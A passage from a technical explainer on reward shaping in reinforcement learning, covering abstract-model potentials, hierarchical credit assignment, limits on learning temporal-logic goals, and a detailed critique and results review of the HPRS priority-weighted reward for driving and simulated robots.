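DiRL also corrects only the choice of stages, not how the agent carries them out. Each edge's policy maximises its own chance of success, so if the easiest part of a room to reach is a dead-end corner, the policy will still go there. *Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning* (2024) addresses this by making each subtask's policy depend on the subtasks still to come.

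### Potentials from an abstract model

A reward machine's potential stays the same until the agent completes a stage. A simplified map can also guide the agent within a stage, as in Cipollone and colleagues' eight-room building. In *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control* (Jewett and Saisubramanian, 2025), an expert supplies such a map, and the potential is the negative of the cost of the best remaining plan.

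Suppose the key is 4 squares away, the door is 6 squares beyond it and the exit is another 3, so the potential is −13. A step towards the key raises the potential to −12 even if it leads away from the exit, because the plan has to go through the key. The planner also gives the agent the next square of the plan as a subgoal, so a single policy can follow plans for many layouts.

The experiments used navigation and object-moving tasks that took hundreds of steps and gave a reward only at the end. With a detailed grid as the map, the method learned faster than four competing methods. An agent trained on layouts with at most one wall across the way succeeded in over 90% of new mazes with two or three walls. Shaping without the subgoals did as well as the full method in a simple maze and almost as well on a key-and-door task, but it fell behind when the layout varied more.

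The map has to contain the right details for the task. A coarser map that recorded only rooms, doors and nearby objects was enough for the key and door task, but it gave the agent almost no guidance in a maze without doors, because the whole maze counted as one room. Jewett and Saisubramanian also had to redraw the map around doors. If one square covered both sides of a locked door, the planner could not determine which side the agent was on and might set an impossible subgoal.

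They prove that even a badly wrong map leaves the best policy unchanged if the learning algorithm converges.

### How credit moves through a hierarchy

Hierarchical control also changes how quickly a reward affects the estimates for earlier states. With one-step updates, a reward after 300 steps took about 300 successes to reach the start. If the higher-level policy uses options that last 50 steps, its update connects the state where an option starts directly to the state where it ends:

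$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\big[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{49} r_{t+49} + \gamma^{50} V(s_{t+50}) - V(s_t)\big]$$

With six such options in a row, the reward reaches the starting state's value estimate after about six successes. *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (de Vries, Moerland and Plaat, 2022) shows that a hierarchical update of this kind is equivalent to an ordinary multistep update with connections that skip over the actions in between. The hierarchical update credits the choice of option but does not identify which of the 50 actions mattered. The lower-level policy has to learn that from its own rewards.

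de Vries and colleagues found that this form of credit assignment could improve performance even after they removed any benefits from exploration and generalisation. That doesn't make it the main reason hierarchies help. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, separated the possible benefits on walking, navigation and object-handling tasks. They traced most of the improvement to better exploration, and simpler exploration methods without a hierarchy performed about as well. The two findings are compatible, because an agent has to reach a reward before it can assign credit for it.

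### Goals without a deadline

Staged tasks often include requirements such as "eventually reach the exit" or "never touch the lava". In linear temporal logic (LTL), these have no time limits and are evaluated over an infinite run. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that this rules out a certain kind of guarantee.

The guarantee, called probably approximately correct (PAC), requires that after a limited number of steps, the learned policy's chance of meeting the goal is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of steps may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but it must suffice for every environment of that size. Yang and colleagues show that an LTL goal has such a guarantee only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to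 determine whether the agent has met it.

Their argument uses two environments that look the same at first. The agent starts in a state with two actions. One leads to the goal with a small probability $p$, the other leads to a trap with probability $p$, and otherwise nothing happens. In the second environment the actions are swapped. An agent that always takes the right action eventually reaches the goal for certain, and one that always takes the wrong action never does. Until it has seen either outcome, the agent can only guess, so the number of samples $N$ has to satisfy

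$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For $\delta = 0.1$, this means at least 161 samples if $p$ is 1% and about 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since $p$ is unknown and can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number is enough. "Never enter the trap" has the same problem. Yang and colleagues also ran existing LTL learning algorithms on such environments and found they needed many more samples as $p$ fell.

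A deadline removes the difficulty. If the agent has to reach the goal within 300 steps and $p$ is one in a million, even the right action succeeds only about 0.03% of the time, so a wrong guess barely lowers the chance of success. Robot training usually has a time limit, and Yang and colleagues count SpectRL among the languages whose goals can be decided within a fixed number of steps.

Discounting works in a similar way, because it gives very late successes almost no value. But it can change which policy is best. With $\gamma = 0.99$, reaching the exit for certain after 300 steps is worth 0.05, while a 10% chance of reaching it after 10 steps is worth 0.09. An agent with the discounted goal therefore prefers the 10% chance, although the certain route is far better under the original goal.

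Another answer is to assume more about the environment, such as a known lower limit on the probability of any possible transition, which rules out the arbitrarily small $p$. Some algorithms instead report the best guarantee they can reach in the time available, which may be no guarantee at all. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) keeps the undiscounted goal and learns a model of the environment. It cites earlier work showing that any statistical guarantee of this kind needs some prior information.

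Under the theorem, a successful training run isn't enough to prove that a robot will avoid the lava forever. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that agents usually fail to learn LTL goals.

### Learning and generating the stages

In all these methods, a person writes down the stages in advance. Researchers have also tried to learn reward machines from experience, which is harder if the labelling function is sometimes wrong. If it wrongly outputs "key" on 1% of steps, then after 100 steps without the key, the machine will have left $u_0$ by mistake in 63% of episodes. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) deals with such errors.

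More recent work uses language models to propose the structure. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) to generate reward machines. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) has a language model divide the task into short subtasks and write a reward for each. It argues that earlier systems, which had the model write one reward function for the whole task, produced overly complicated code and often needed human feedback or extensive search to get it right.

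The effect of a mistake in the generated stages depends on how the agent uses them. If they only supply a potential, a wrong or missing stage may slow learning, but the base reward still defines the task. If the generated machine supplies the base reward, its mistakes become part of the task. Suppose the designer wants the agent to collect the key and bring it to the exit, but the machine leaves out the key. The best policy for that machine goes straight to the exit and gets a perfect score, so the designer can't detect the missing stage from the score.

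## Weighting requirements by their priority

Reward machines and graphs of subtasks keep track of stages, but the driving task ranks its requirements by importance. A plain sum of scores doesn't reflect that ranking, which is why a parked car could score better than one that finished its lap. One remedy is gating, which counts a lower-priority requirement only to the extent that the agent meets the higher-priority ones.

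HPRS, the method designed for the driving task, builds gating into a potential. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues first described the method in 2021 and give the full version in *HPRS* (2025). The designer writes down the requirements, and a program turns them into a reward with no weights to tune.

### Four kinds of requirement

Each requirement consists of one of four operators and a condition on the state. The condition is an inequality of the form $f(s) \ge 0$. For example, "the speed is at least 2 metres per second" becomes $f(s) = v - 2$, where $v$ is the speed.

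| Operator | When an episode satisfies it | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensure | The condition holds at every step | Safety | The car's distance from the wall stays above zero |
| Achieve | The condition holds at one step or more | Target | The car completes the lap |
| Conquer | The condition holds from some step until the end | Target | A lunar lander reaches its pad and stays there |
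| Encourage | Always | Comfort | The steering angle stays within the comfortable limit |

An "encourage" requirement counts as satisfied whatever the agent does, and affects only the shaping reward.

Under both "achieve" and "conquer", the agent gets a base reward of 1 at any step where the target condition holds, but the totals differ. The car's episode ends when it completes the lap, so it gets this reward once. A lander that reaches its pad with 400 steps left gets it about 400 times if it stays there, so it has a reason to arrive early.

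Each operator also belongs to a class, which determines the priority of its requirements. A task must have exactly one target, and the designer cannot rank requirements within a class.

### Turning conditions into scores

HPRS gives each requirement a score, $r$, between 0 and 1 in every state. A safety requirement scores 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it does not. The target and comfort requirements have graded scores:

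$$r = 1 - \frac{\min(0, f(s))}{l}$$

Here $l$ is the lowest value $f$ can take, which is negative. If the condition holds, the minimum is 0 and the score is 1. At the worst possible violation, the score is 0.

In Berducci and colleagues' settings for the driving task, the minimum comfortable speed is 2 metres per second. A stationary car has $f = -2$, so $l = -2$. At 1.5 metres per second, $f = -0.5$ and the score is $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. The comfortable steering limit is a tenth of the largest angle. Steering at 55% of the largest angle, halfway between the limit and the worst case, gives a score of 0.5. For the lap, $f$ is the completed fraction minus 1, so the score is the completed fraction.

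These scores avoid two problems with robustness. They are capped at 1, so a large margin on one requirement cannot offset a violation of another. Dividing by $l$ also removes the units, so a distance in metres doesn't outweigh one in fractions of a lap. The designer still has to choose a sensible worst case. A car half a metre outside its comfortable distance from the centre scores 0.5 if the worst case is 1 metre, but 0.95 if the designer enters 10 metres.

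The 0-or-1 safety score is the same for a car one centimetre from the wall as for a car in the middle of the track. Only the score for the comfort requirement to keep to the centre falls gradually as the car drifts towards the wall. But a graded safety score would weaken the gate. If a light collision scored 0.9, for example, the car would keep 90% of the potential it had earned from everything else.

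### The hierarchical potential

The potential, $\Psi$, adds up all the scores after multiplying each one by the scores of every higher-priority requirement:

$$\Psi(s) = \sum_{\varphi} \Big(\prod_{\varphi' \prec \varphi} r(\varphi', s)\Big)\, r(\varphi, s)$$

The symbol $\varphi$ stands for a requirement, and $\varphi' \prec \varphi$ means that $\varphi'$ has higher priority than $\varphi$. Let $S$ be the car's safety score, $L$ the completed fraction of the lap and $C$ the sum of the five comfort scores. The potential is then

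$$\Psi = S + S L + S L C = S\,\big(1 + L(1 + C)\big)$$

| State | $S$ | $L$ | $C$ | $\Psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, anywhere on the track | 0 | any | any | 0 |
| On the starting line | 1 | 0 | any | 1 |
| 0.6 of a lap, no comfort | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Complete lap, no comfort | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Half a lap, full comfort | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 + 0.5 + 2.5 = 4.0 |
| Complete lap, full comfort | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

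The car never reaches the limiting case of a zero comfort sum. It cannot drive too slowly and too fast at once, so at least one of the two speed requirements always scores 1. With $C = 1$, the potential is 2.2 after 0.6 of a lap and 3 after a full lap.

The agent receives the change in potential on top of the base reward $R$:

$$R' = R + \Psi(s') - \Psi(s)$$

Covering another 1% of the lap adds 0.06 to the reward of a fully comfortable car, but only 0.01 to that of a car with no comfort. Comfort also counts for more as the lap goes on. Raising one comfort score by 0.5 adds 0.05 after a tenth of the lap and 0.45 after nine tenths. A car that has barely left the starting line therefore gets almost no reward for keeping to the centre, even though only this requirement indicates that the wall is near.

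The tight turn from the driving task shows how these rewards weigh comfort against safety. Suppose the car is halfway round the lap with full comfort and a potential of 4.0. If it steers at 55% of the largest angle, its steering score falls to 0.5 and its potential falls by 0.25, to 3.75. Covering 5% of the lap in the turn then adds about 0.28, and the car regains the lost steering score when it straightens out. If it instead keeps the wheel within the comfortable limit and hits the wall, it loses 4.0. Berducci and colleagues show the same pattern in a simulated lap, where the comfort scores dip near turns and obstacles while the safety score stays at 1.

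### What the agent needs to see

A potential must depend only on the state, but two of the comfort requirements concern the car's commands, which are actions and are not part of the formal state in the driving example. In the experiments, Berducci and colleagues add the last three actions to the agent's observations. The steering angle and the change in commands are then part of the state, so the potential can use them.

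Lap progress is harder to infer from the agent's observations, which consist of distances from a laser scanner, its speed and its recent actions. Each training episode starts at a random place on the track, so two cars can have identical observations at the same bend when one has completed 20% of its lap and the other 90%. Jerky steering reduces the second car's potential by 4.5 times as much, but the observations don't distinguish the two cases. The shaping theorem still applies to the full state, although the rewards may be harder for the agent to predict.

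### When the higher priority loses

Gating gives safety a strict priority in the potential. Any state without a collision has a potential of at least 1, while a state with a collision has a potential of 0. The same is true with several safety requirements. With three, a state that meets all of them has a potential of at least 3, while a state that fails any of them has at most 2 because its target and comfort terms are zero.

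The target has no such priority over comfort. Half a lap with full comfort has a potential of 4.0, twice that of a complete lap with no comfort. A fully comfortable car exceeds the potential of that complete lap after a sixth of the track. If the uncomfortable car has a more realistic $C = 1$, the comfortable car needs a third of the track to exceed its full-lap potential.

The number of comfort requirements therefore acts as a weight that the designer never entered. If the designer listed only one, the comfortable car would need to complete half a lap to outscore a car that finished with no comfort. Splitting "smooth commands" into smooth steering and smooth acceleration would double the weight of smoothness.

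Gating prevents comfort from counting when there is no progress, which solves the problem of the car parked on the starting line. But once the car makes some progress, comfort and progress are multiplied together, so a large amount of one can compensate for a shortage of the other.

### Rules that always take precedence

Strict priority needs a different construction. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) develops one for self-driving cars, which face conflicting demands from law, ethics and local driving culture. A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority order. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it, and the rulebook ranks whole outcomes by these violations.

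If the driving requirements formed a rulebook, covering 0.6 or even 0.501 of the lap without a collision would beat covering half of it, however uncomfortable the ride.

The result is a pre-order, which can leave two outcomes tied or unranked. For example, one car might complete the lap with smoother commands while another keeps closer to the centre. If neither comfort rule outranks the other, the rulebook may rank neither car above the other. This is reasonable when the designer has no preference, but a standard reinforcement learning algorithm needs a single reward value for every step. Berducci and colleagues point out that rulebooks evaluate behaviour a planner has produced and do not provide a way to learn a policy.

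*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) represents a strict priority order of rules as a single score by giving each rule more weight than all lower-priority rules combined. For example, three rules could have weights of 4, 2 and 1, in order of importance. Satisfying only the top rule would then score 4, which is more than the 3 for satisfying only the other two.

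A planner can then search for the trajectory with the highest score instead of working through every combination of satisfied and violated rules. The method uses a differentiable version of the reward, which changes smoothly as a margin goes from negative to positive, so the planner can improve a trajectory gradually. In an example with two rules, satisfying only the more important one scores higher than satisfying only the less important one.

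Weights like these grow quickly with the number of requirements. If each weight is double the next, the highest of seven is 64 times the lowest, and the highest of 20 is about 524,000 times the lowest. A planner with a model of the car's motion can still compare such scores, but a learning agent has to estimate them from noisy experience, and small variations in the top requirement could hide differences in the bottom ones. HPRS avoids this growth because each requirement contributes at most 1.

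Strict weights also work only for scores that take a limited number of values, such as satisfied or violated. Lap progress is continuous, so no finite weight covers every possible difference. The weight on progress would have to exceed 50 for an extra 0.1 of a lap to outweigh all five comfort scores, and 5,000 for an extra 0.001. A rulebook has no such limit because it compares the progress of two cars directly.

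Berducci and colleagues use strict weights themselves, but for judging trained agents and not for training them. Their policy assessment metric is

$$F = \sigma_S + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma_T + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\bar{\sigma}_C$$

where $\sigma_S$ is 1 if the episode satisfied every safety requirement, $\sigma_T$ is 1 if it satisfied the target, and $\bar{\sigma}_C$ is the average share of steps on which the comfort conditions held. A safe, complete lap with no comfort scores 1.5. A safe, unfinished lap with full comfort scores 1.25, so the metric ranks these two episodes the other way round from $\Psi$.

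Even this ranking is strict only for single episodes. A policy that always drives safely and comfortably but never finishes averages 1.25, while one that finishes with full comfort in 80% of episodes and crashes in the other 20% averages at least 1.4. A larger safety weight would reverse the order of these two policies, but any finite weight still allows some small risk of crashing in exchange for a better chance of finishing.

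### Why exact invariance would leave comfort out

Berducci and colleagues present HPRS as a reward that reflects the whole priority order and leaves the best policy unchanged. These aims conflict because the shaping theorem guarantees only that the best policy under the base reward stays the best, and the car's base reward depends only on completing the lap.

If the theorem applied exactly, comfort would not affect which policies are best. Two cars that finish equally often and equally fast would be equally good, even if one drove jerkily the whole way. A crash would also be no worse than running out of time, because both have a base reward of zero.

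The comfort terms could still affect what the agent learns, because training usually stops before the policy is optimal and shaping influences which good policy the agent finds first. In the experiments, agents trained with the comfort terms drove more comfortably on most measures than agents trained without them. This result is compatible with exact invariance, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the difference to persist if training continued.

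### The potential at the end of an episode

The proof that Berducci and colleagues give covers episodes without discounting, so $\gamma = 1$. It starts from the best action values for the base reward, $Q^*$, and subtracts the potential:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Psi(s)$$

The proof shows that these are the optimal action values for the shaped task, so shaping does not change the best action in any state, as in the general theorem.

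The argument has a gap at the end of an episode. No reward follows, so the value there must be zero under both rewards. But the formula for $\hat{Q}$ gives $-\Psi(s_{\text{end}})$, so the final potential must also be zero. In the driving task, it is zero after a crash but not after a finish or a timeout. As Grześ showed for shaping in general, the designer has to set the potential to zero at every ending.

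The following calculations, which are not from the HPRS paper, show what this changes. They sum the undiscounted rewards for episodes that begin on the starting line, where $\Psi = 1$. "Rough" means that one comfort requirement scores 1 in the final state and the others score 0.

| How the episode ends | Base reward | With shaping, final potential set to zero | With shaping, final potential kept |
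|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Timeout on the starting line | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Timeout after 0.6 of a lap, full comfort | 0 | −1 | 3.6 |
| Complete lap, rough | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Complete lap, full comfort | 1 | 0 | 7 |

Setting the final potential to zero subtracts 1 from every total, so the ranking is the same as under the base reward. Keeping the final potential ranks a crash below a timeout, as the priority order requires. But it also ranks a car that drives comfortably and runs out of time above one that drives roughly and completes the lap, even though the target has priority over comfort.

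The intermediate potentials cancel, so these totals depend only on the final state. Without discounting, a car that drove jerkily until just before the finish line could earn as much as one that drove smoothly throughout.

The final potential can also change which of two policies is better. Suppose policy X finishes 90% of episodes and crashes in the other 10%. Policy Y finishes 85% and never crashes, but runs out of time in the remaining 15% with a potential of 4. Both finish with full comfort, where the base reward and the final potential add up to 8. Leaving out the starting potential, which is the same for both, the average totals are

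$$X:\ 0.90 \times 8 + 0.10 \times 0 = 7.2 \qquad\quad Y:\ 0.85 \times 8 + 0.15 \times 4 = 7.4$$

X scores higher than Y under the base reward, 0.90 to 0.85, but Y scores higher under the shaped reward. A designer who puts safety first would probably prefer Y too, so here the broken guarantee helps. But the shaped ranking depends on where Y runs out of time. If Y's potential at the timeout were below about 2.7, which a fully comfortable car reaches after a little over a quarter of a lap, X would score higher under the shaped reward too, even though Y would be just as safe.

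### The missing discount factor

The printed formula, $\Psi(s') - \Psi(s)$, matches the theorem only when $\gamma = 1$, but Berducci and colleagues list $\gamma = 0.99$ among their training settings. The correct shaping reward would then be $0.99\,\Psi(s') - \Psi(s)$, so the printed version adds $0.01\,\Psi(s')$ to the agent's reward at every step.

This extra reward can reach 0.07 per step, since the potential can be as high as 7. That is about as large as the reward for driving forward, which is 0.06 per step for a fully comfortable car that completes the lap in 100 steps.

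With discounting, comfort during the drive no longer cancels out. Suppose two cars complete the lap in 100 steps at a steady pace, one with $C = 5$ throughout and the other with $C = 1$. The discounted base reward is about 0.37 for both. If the designer uses the printed formula and keeps the final potential, the return is about 2.54 higher for the car with $C = 5$, with 1.06 coming from the potentials along the way and 1.48 from the final one. Comfort then affects which policy is best, but only because the reward does not have the form the theorem requires.

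Correcting only the final potential would make the problem worse. Suppose a fully comfortable car has completed 99% of the lap and has a potential of 6.94. If the final potential is zero but the formula still lacks $\gamma$, crossing the line gives $1 - 6.94 = -5.94$. If the car could stop at once, it would lose 0.99 for its minimum speed score, then receive nothing until the timeout. With 100 steps left, its discounted return would be about −3.2, so stopping just before the finish would be better than crossing it. If the formula also includes $\gamma$, stopping loses 6.94 in total, and crossing the line is better again.

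The published descriptions do not show whether the training program discounts $\Psi(s')$ or sets final potentials to zero. Berducci and colleagues write that they implemented the reward as printed, which would mean without $\gamma$, but they do not mention a special rule for final states. The description of their released code, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *reward_shaping* page, gives the command for training with HPRS but covers neither point. The calculations above therefore apply to the formulas and may not describe the training runs.

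The size of the effect also depends on the task. The lunar lander task has two safety requirements, one target and two comfort requirements, so its potential cannot exceed 5. If the lander can receive a base reward of 1 at each of several hundred steps on the pad, a final potential of 5 matters much less than it does for the car, which receives its base reward only once.

A designer who wants comfort and safety to affect the best policy can include them in the base reward. For example, the agent could receive the assessment metric $F$ at the end of each episode, with HPRS supplying more frequent rewards before then. Shaping would then preserve a best policy that accounts for all seven requirements, provided that it uses the correct discount factor and the final potentials are zero. The state would have to record any past violations and the comfort so far, because $F$ depends on the whole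 episode. The designer could also use constrained learning, which replaces the weight on safety with a limit on how often the agent may violate a safety requirement.

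## How priority-weighted rewards performed on robots

A reward can train good agents even if the proof behind it has gaps, so only experiments can show how well HPRS works. Berducci and colleagues (2025) tested it on eight simulated tasks with five to seven requirements each.

Two of the tasks involve driving. One is the lap from the earlier sections, and in the other the car follows another vehicle at a comfortable distance. A lunar lander has to get past an obstacle to reach its landing pad. A two-legged walker crosses flat ground in one task and ground with holes and obstacles in another. A four-legged "ant" and a humanoid with 17 joints have to walk to a goal. In the last task, a cart balancing a pole has to pass under an obstacle that the upright pole would hit. The cart has to let the pole tip, giving up comfort (a balanced pole) to reach the target.

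Berducci and colleagues trained ten agents for each combination of task and reward, each with a different random seed, and ran each trained agent for 50 episodes. They used SAC, a standard off-policy algorithm, for six tasks and PPO for the ant and the humanoid. HPRS worked with both algorithms, but no task used both, so the results don't show how much the choice of algorithm matters. The researchers tuned SAC's settings using the original rewards, so the tuning gave HPRS no advantage.

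The experiments compared HPRS with five other rewards. One was the expert-made reward that came with each environment. Two came from temporal logic. TLTL scores the whole episode by its robustness, and BHNR, by Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, uses a sliding window. The other two were weighted sums, one with equal weights and one with weights of 1 for safety, 0.5 for the target and 0.25 for comfort.

### The assessment metric

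Returns from different reward functions are not comparable, so Berducci and colleagues tracked training with their policy assessment metric, $F$, which gives safety a weight of 1, the target 1/2 and comfort 1/4.

The metric uses the same priority order as HPRS. This may put the expert rewards at a disadvantage, because their designers wrote them for the original environments, not for these lists of requirements. This concern applies less to the comparison with decreasing weights, which uses the same three numbers as the metric.

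Averaging $F$ can also hide safety failures, so separate success rates are more informative. On the lunar lander, agents trained with the expert reward were safe in 98% of episodes and landed on the pad in 72%. HPRS agents were safe in 91% and landed on the pad every time they were safe. Excluding comfort, the expert reward averages 0.98 + 0.36 = 1.34 and HPRS averages 0.91 + 0.455 = 1.365. HPRS therefore scores higher, although a designer who puts safety strictly first would prefer the expert reward.

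### Results on the eight tasks

In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of episodes that met every safety requirement, and the second is the percentage that also reached the target.

| Task | HPRS | Expert reward | Equal weights | Decreasing weights | TLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 92 / 87 | 87 / 78 | 94 / 90 | 88 / 78 | 31 / 0 |
| Lunar lander | 91 / 91 | 98 / 72 | 91 / 91 | 94 / 91 | 92 / 0 |
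| Walker, flat ground | 96 / 96 | 99 / 99 | 40 / 40 | 43 / 43 | 96 / 45 |
| Walker, hard ground | 85 / 85 | 84 / 29 | 7 / 3 | 6 / 3 | 98 / 0 |
| Driving a lap | 97 / 73 | 74 / 74 | 99 / 69 | 96 / 75 | 38 / 32 |
| Following a vehicle | 100 / 99 | 97 / 97 | 74 / 73 | 82 / 81 | 94 / 12 |
| Ant | 90 / 90 | 96 / 96 | 85 / 73 | 94 / 7 | 97 / 0 |
| Humanoid | 99 / 74 | 99 / 99 | 88 / 0 | 95 / 0 | 99 / 0 |

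HPRS's main advantage is consistency. Its agents reached the target safely in at least 73% of episodes on every task. The success rate with the expert reward fell to 29% on hard ground, and with each of the other rewards it fell to zero on at least one task.

HPRS was not usually the best reward. It had the highest rate of safe success on hard ground and when following a vehicle, and tied with both weighted sums on the lander. The expert reward did better on flat ground, the ant and the humanoid, where it led by 25 percentage points. On driving a lap, the task that motivated HPRS, the weighted sum with decreasing weights scored 75% and HPRS scored 73%, a difference of ten episodes out of 500, which is too small to show that either is better.

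Averaged over all eight tasks, HPRS agents reached the target safely in 87% of episodes, compared with about 80% for the expert reward. This lead comes entirely from the hard-ground walker. Without that task, the expert reward averages 88% and HPRS 87%. Berducci and colleagues note that their result depends on the training budget, which was 3 million steps for that task, so the expert reward might catch up with longer training.

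The success rates are averages over only ten agents. HPRS's 90% on the ant could mean that nine agents always succeed and one never does, or that each of the ten fails a tenth of the time. A gap as large as 85% to 29% is unlikely to be chance, but a gap of a few points could easily be.

Berducci and colleagues had already published the results for five of the tasks in 2021, with identical success rates, so the 2025 figures do not independently confirm them. The cart and pole, the ant and the humanoid were new in 2025, and HPRS came second on all three.

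Safety was below 100% on seven of the eight tasks, even though it has the highest priority. On the lander, the ant and both walking tasks, HPRS agents reached the target in every safe episode. On the lap and humanoid tasks, they stayed safe but didn't reach the target in about a quarter of episodes.

### Why the other rewards failed

The humanoid trained with TLTL was safe in 99% of episodes but never reached the goal, and the hard-ground walker was safe in 98% but never got across. Berducci and colleagues attribute such results to masking, but TLTL also gives its reward only at the end of the episode, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the failure comes from masking rather than delayed reward.

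BHNR rewards the agent more often but did even worse. Its agents reached the target safely on only one task, the lander, in 49% of episodes. They completed no safe episodes with the cart and pole, the lap or the humanoid.

The weighted sums were sensitive to their weights. Moving from equal to decreasing weights raised the success rate for following a vehicle from 73% to 81%, but lowered it for the ant from 73% to 7%. A designer would have had to train agents with both versions to find this out. HPRS avoids this search, which is probably its clearest practical benefit.

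The decreasing weights also enforce the priority order only loosely. If each comfort requirement has a weight of 0.25, the five in the lap task add up to 1.25, more than twice the weight of the target. A car parked in the middle of the track then scores 2.0, while one that completes the lap but meets only one comfort requirement scores 1.75. HPRS beat two weighted sums on the harder tasks, but Berducci and colleagues did not try steeper weights, and a carefully tuned sum might have done better.

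The experiments also don't isolate the effect of gating. The cleanest test would keep the HPRS potential and replace only its products with a plain sum of the same scores. Berducci and colleagues say their weighted sums combine separate rewards for each requirement, but don't specify whether those rewards are the scores themselves or changes in the scores. If they are the scores, the two methods differ in more than gating, because an agent trained on a weighted sum can collect reward by remaining in a comfortable state.

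### Training without the comfort requirements

Berducci and colleagues trained agents with only the safety and target terms of HPRS, leaving out comfort, and measured how often each comfort condition held. These are the results for driving a lap.

| Comfort requirement | With comfort terms | Without comfort terms |
|---|---|---|
| Keep close to the centre | 39% of steps | 33% |
| Stay above the minimum speed | 48% | 89% |
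| Stay below the maximum speed | 99% | 36% |
| Steer within the comfortable limit | 27% | 8% |
| Change commands smoothly | 70% | 32% |

The comfort terms made the car drive more slowly and smoothly. It almost stopped exceeding the maximum speed, but spent about half its time below the minimum. Averaged over the five requirements, comfort rose from 40% to 57%. These changes are compatible with the shaping theorem, since training stops before the policy is optimal.

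A similar trade-off occurred when the car followed another vehicle. With the comfort terms, the car stayed within the maximum following distance on 90% of steps, up from 61%, but kept the minimum distance on only 55%, down from 85%. Most drivers would consider the minimum distance more important, but HPRS cannot rank requirements within a class. To prioritize it, the designer would have to make it a safety requirement, and then any step that violated it would end the episode.

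The comfort terms had the largest effect on the ant. It limited the effort of its movements on 59% of steps, up from 2%, and kept its joints within their limits on 55%, up from 1%. But it almost never moved at the required minimum speed, even though it reached its goal in 90% of episodes. The humanoid met its minimum speed on only 1% of steps, which may explain why a quarter of its episodes were safe but unfinished.

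Comfort was close to 100% in the lander and cart-pole tasks, with or without the comfort terms. The cart-pole task was meant to force a conflict between comfort and the target, but the pole was out of balance too briefly to affect the rounded average.

Berducci and colleagues conclude that HPRS improves comfort without compromising safety or the target. Their ablation supports only the claim about comfort, because they report comfort scores but no safety or success rates for the agents trained without comfort terms. The comfort terms might have reduced safety, or improved it by slowing the car down.

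They also report a combined success rate, which weights safe success by comfort. On this measure, HPRS is within three percentage points of the best reward on every task, which is why they claim it is always close to the best. On safe success alone, it is within three points on only six of the eight tasks. The combined rate is also hard to reconcile with the ablation. On flat ground, the walker succeeded in 96% of episodes and met its comfort requirements on about 93% of steps, which should give a combined rate of about 89%. They report 48% and do not explain the difference.

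### Two tests on small cars

Berducci and colleagues then transferred two driving policies from simulation to real cars at one-tenth scale. Each car had a laser scanner with a range of 10 metres and received new commands ten times a second. At the simulator's top speed of 3.5 to 4 metres per second, a car would travel up to 40 centimetres between commands.

The researchers built the tracks in their laboratory, mapped them and loaded the maps into the simulator. The lap policy trained on a narrow 21-metre track with tight turns and a 52-metre track with long straights, then drove a real car on the narrow one. The following policy trained and drove on the same 13.5-metre track. During training, the simulator randomly varied the steering response, speed response, top speed and speed sensor noise so that the policies would cope with some differences between the simulated and real cars.

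The car completed a full lap, and in the second test it followed another vehicle safely. Berducci and colleagues do not report how many attempts they made or how many failed, so the tests show that an HPRS policy can work on a real car, but not how reliably. Even ten laps in a row without a crash would not rule out a crash rate of one in four.

They credit the smoother commands with making the transfer possible, since a motor cannot follow commands that jump between extremes. This is plausible, but they report no real-car tests of a policy trained without comfort terms or with another reward. The policies had also already seen the test tracks in simulation, so the tests don't show how the policies would handle a new track.

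### Limits and later work

None of the tasks had more than seven requirements, and Berducci and colleagues describe handling larger numbers of conflicting requirements as an open problem. Their graded scores also work best when the quantities they measure change smoothly, like speed or distance. If a requirement depends on a sudden event, such as a switch turning on or off, its score doesn't rise as the agent gets closer to meeting it.

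They re-implemented the comparison rewards to work with current software and acknowledge that this makes exact reproduction difficult. An error in one of these versions could make HPRS look better than it is. This matters most for BHNR, because its very low scores could come from either the method itself or an error in the re-implementation. They released a software library that includes HPRS and the comparison methods, so other researchers can check the implementations.

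No other group appears to have published a replication of HPRS, or a direct comparison with it on robots, by October 2026. *TGPO* (2025) tests a method for signal temporal logic on five simulated systems, including an ant, with ten tasks for each. It compares the method with five others, none of them HPRS. The two methods also suit different tasks, since HPRS allows only one target and its operators have no time limits of their own.

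*Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) applies a priority order to driving. It arranges safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules in a graph inspired by rulebooks, and uses the graph to set their weights in a summed reward. When an event such as a collision ends the episode, only that event counts towards the reward at that step, so good progress or comfort at the same moment cannot offset it.

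*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) keeps the rewards separate and compares actions one objective at a time, starting with the highest priority. A lower-priority objective affects the choice between two actions only if the higher ones don't settle it. If braking is clearly safer than accelerating, for example, no gain in progress or comfort can reverse that choice. This is stricter than HPRS, where comfort can make up for missing progress. However, the method needs a fixed set of actions to compare, while the HPRS car chooses its speed and steering angle from a continuous range.

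## Priorities in the rubrics that train language models

The requirements for a language model's answers can also differ in importance. In answering a medical question, the first priority is to send the patient to hospital if necessary, the second is to explain the likely causes, and the third is formatting. A program can't check the quality of medical advice the way it can check arithmetic, so developers often have another language model score the answer against a rubric, which is a weighted checklist. The reward is usually a weighted sum of the scores for each criterion, which has the weakness that meeting easy criteria can make up for failing an important one.

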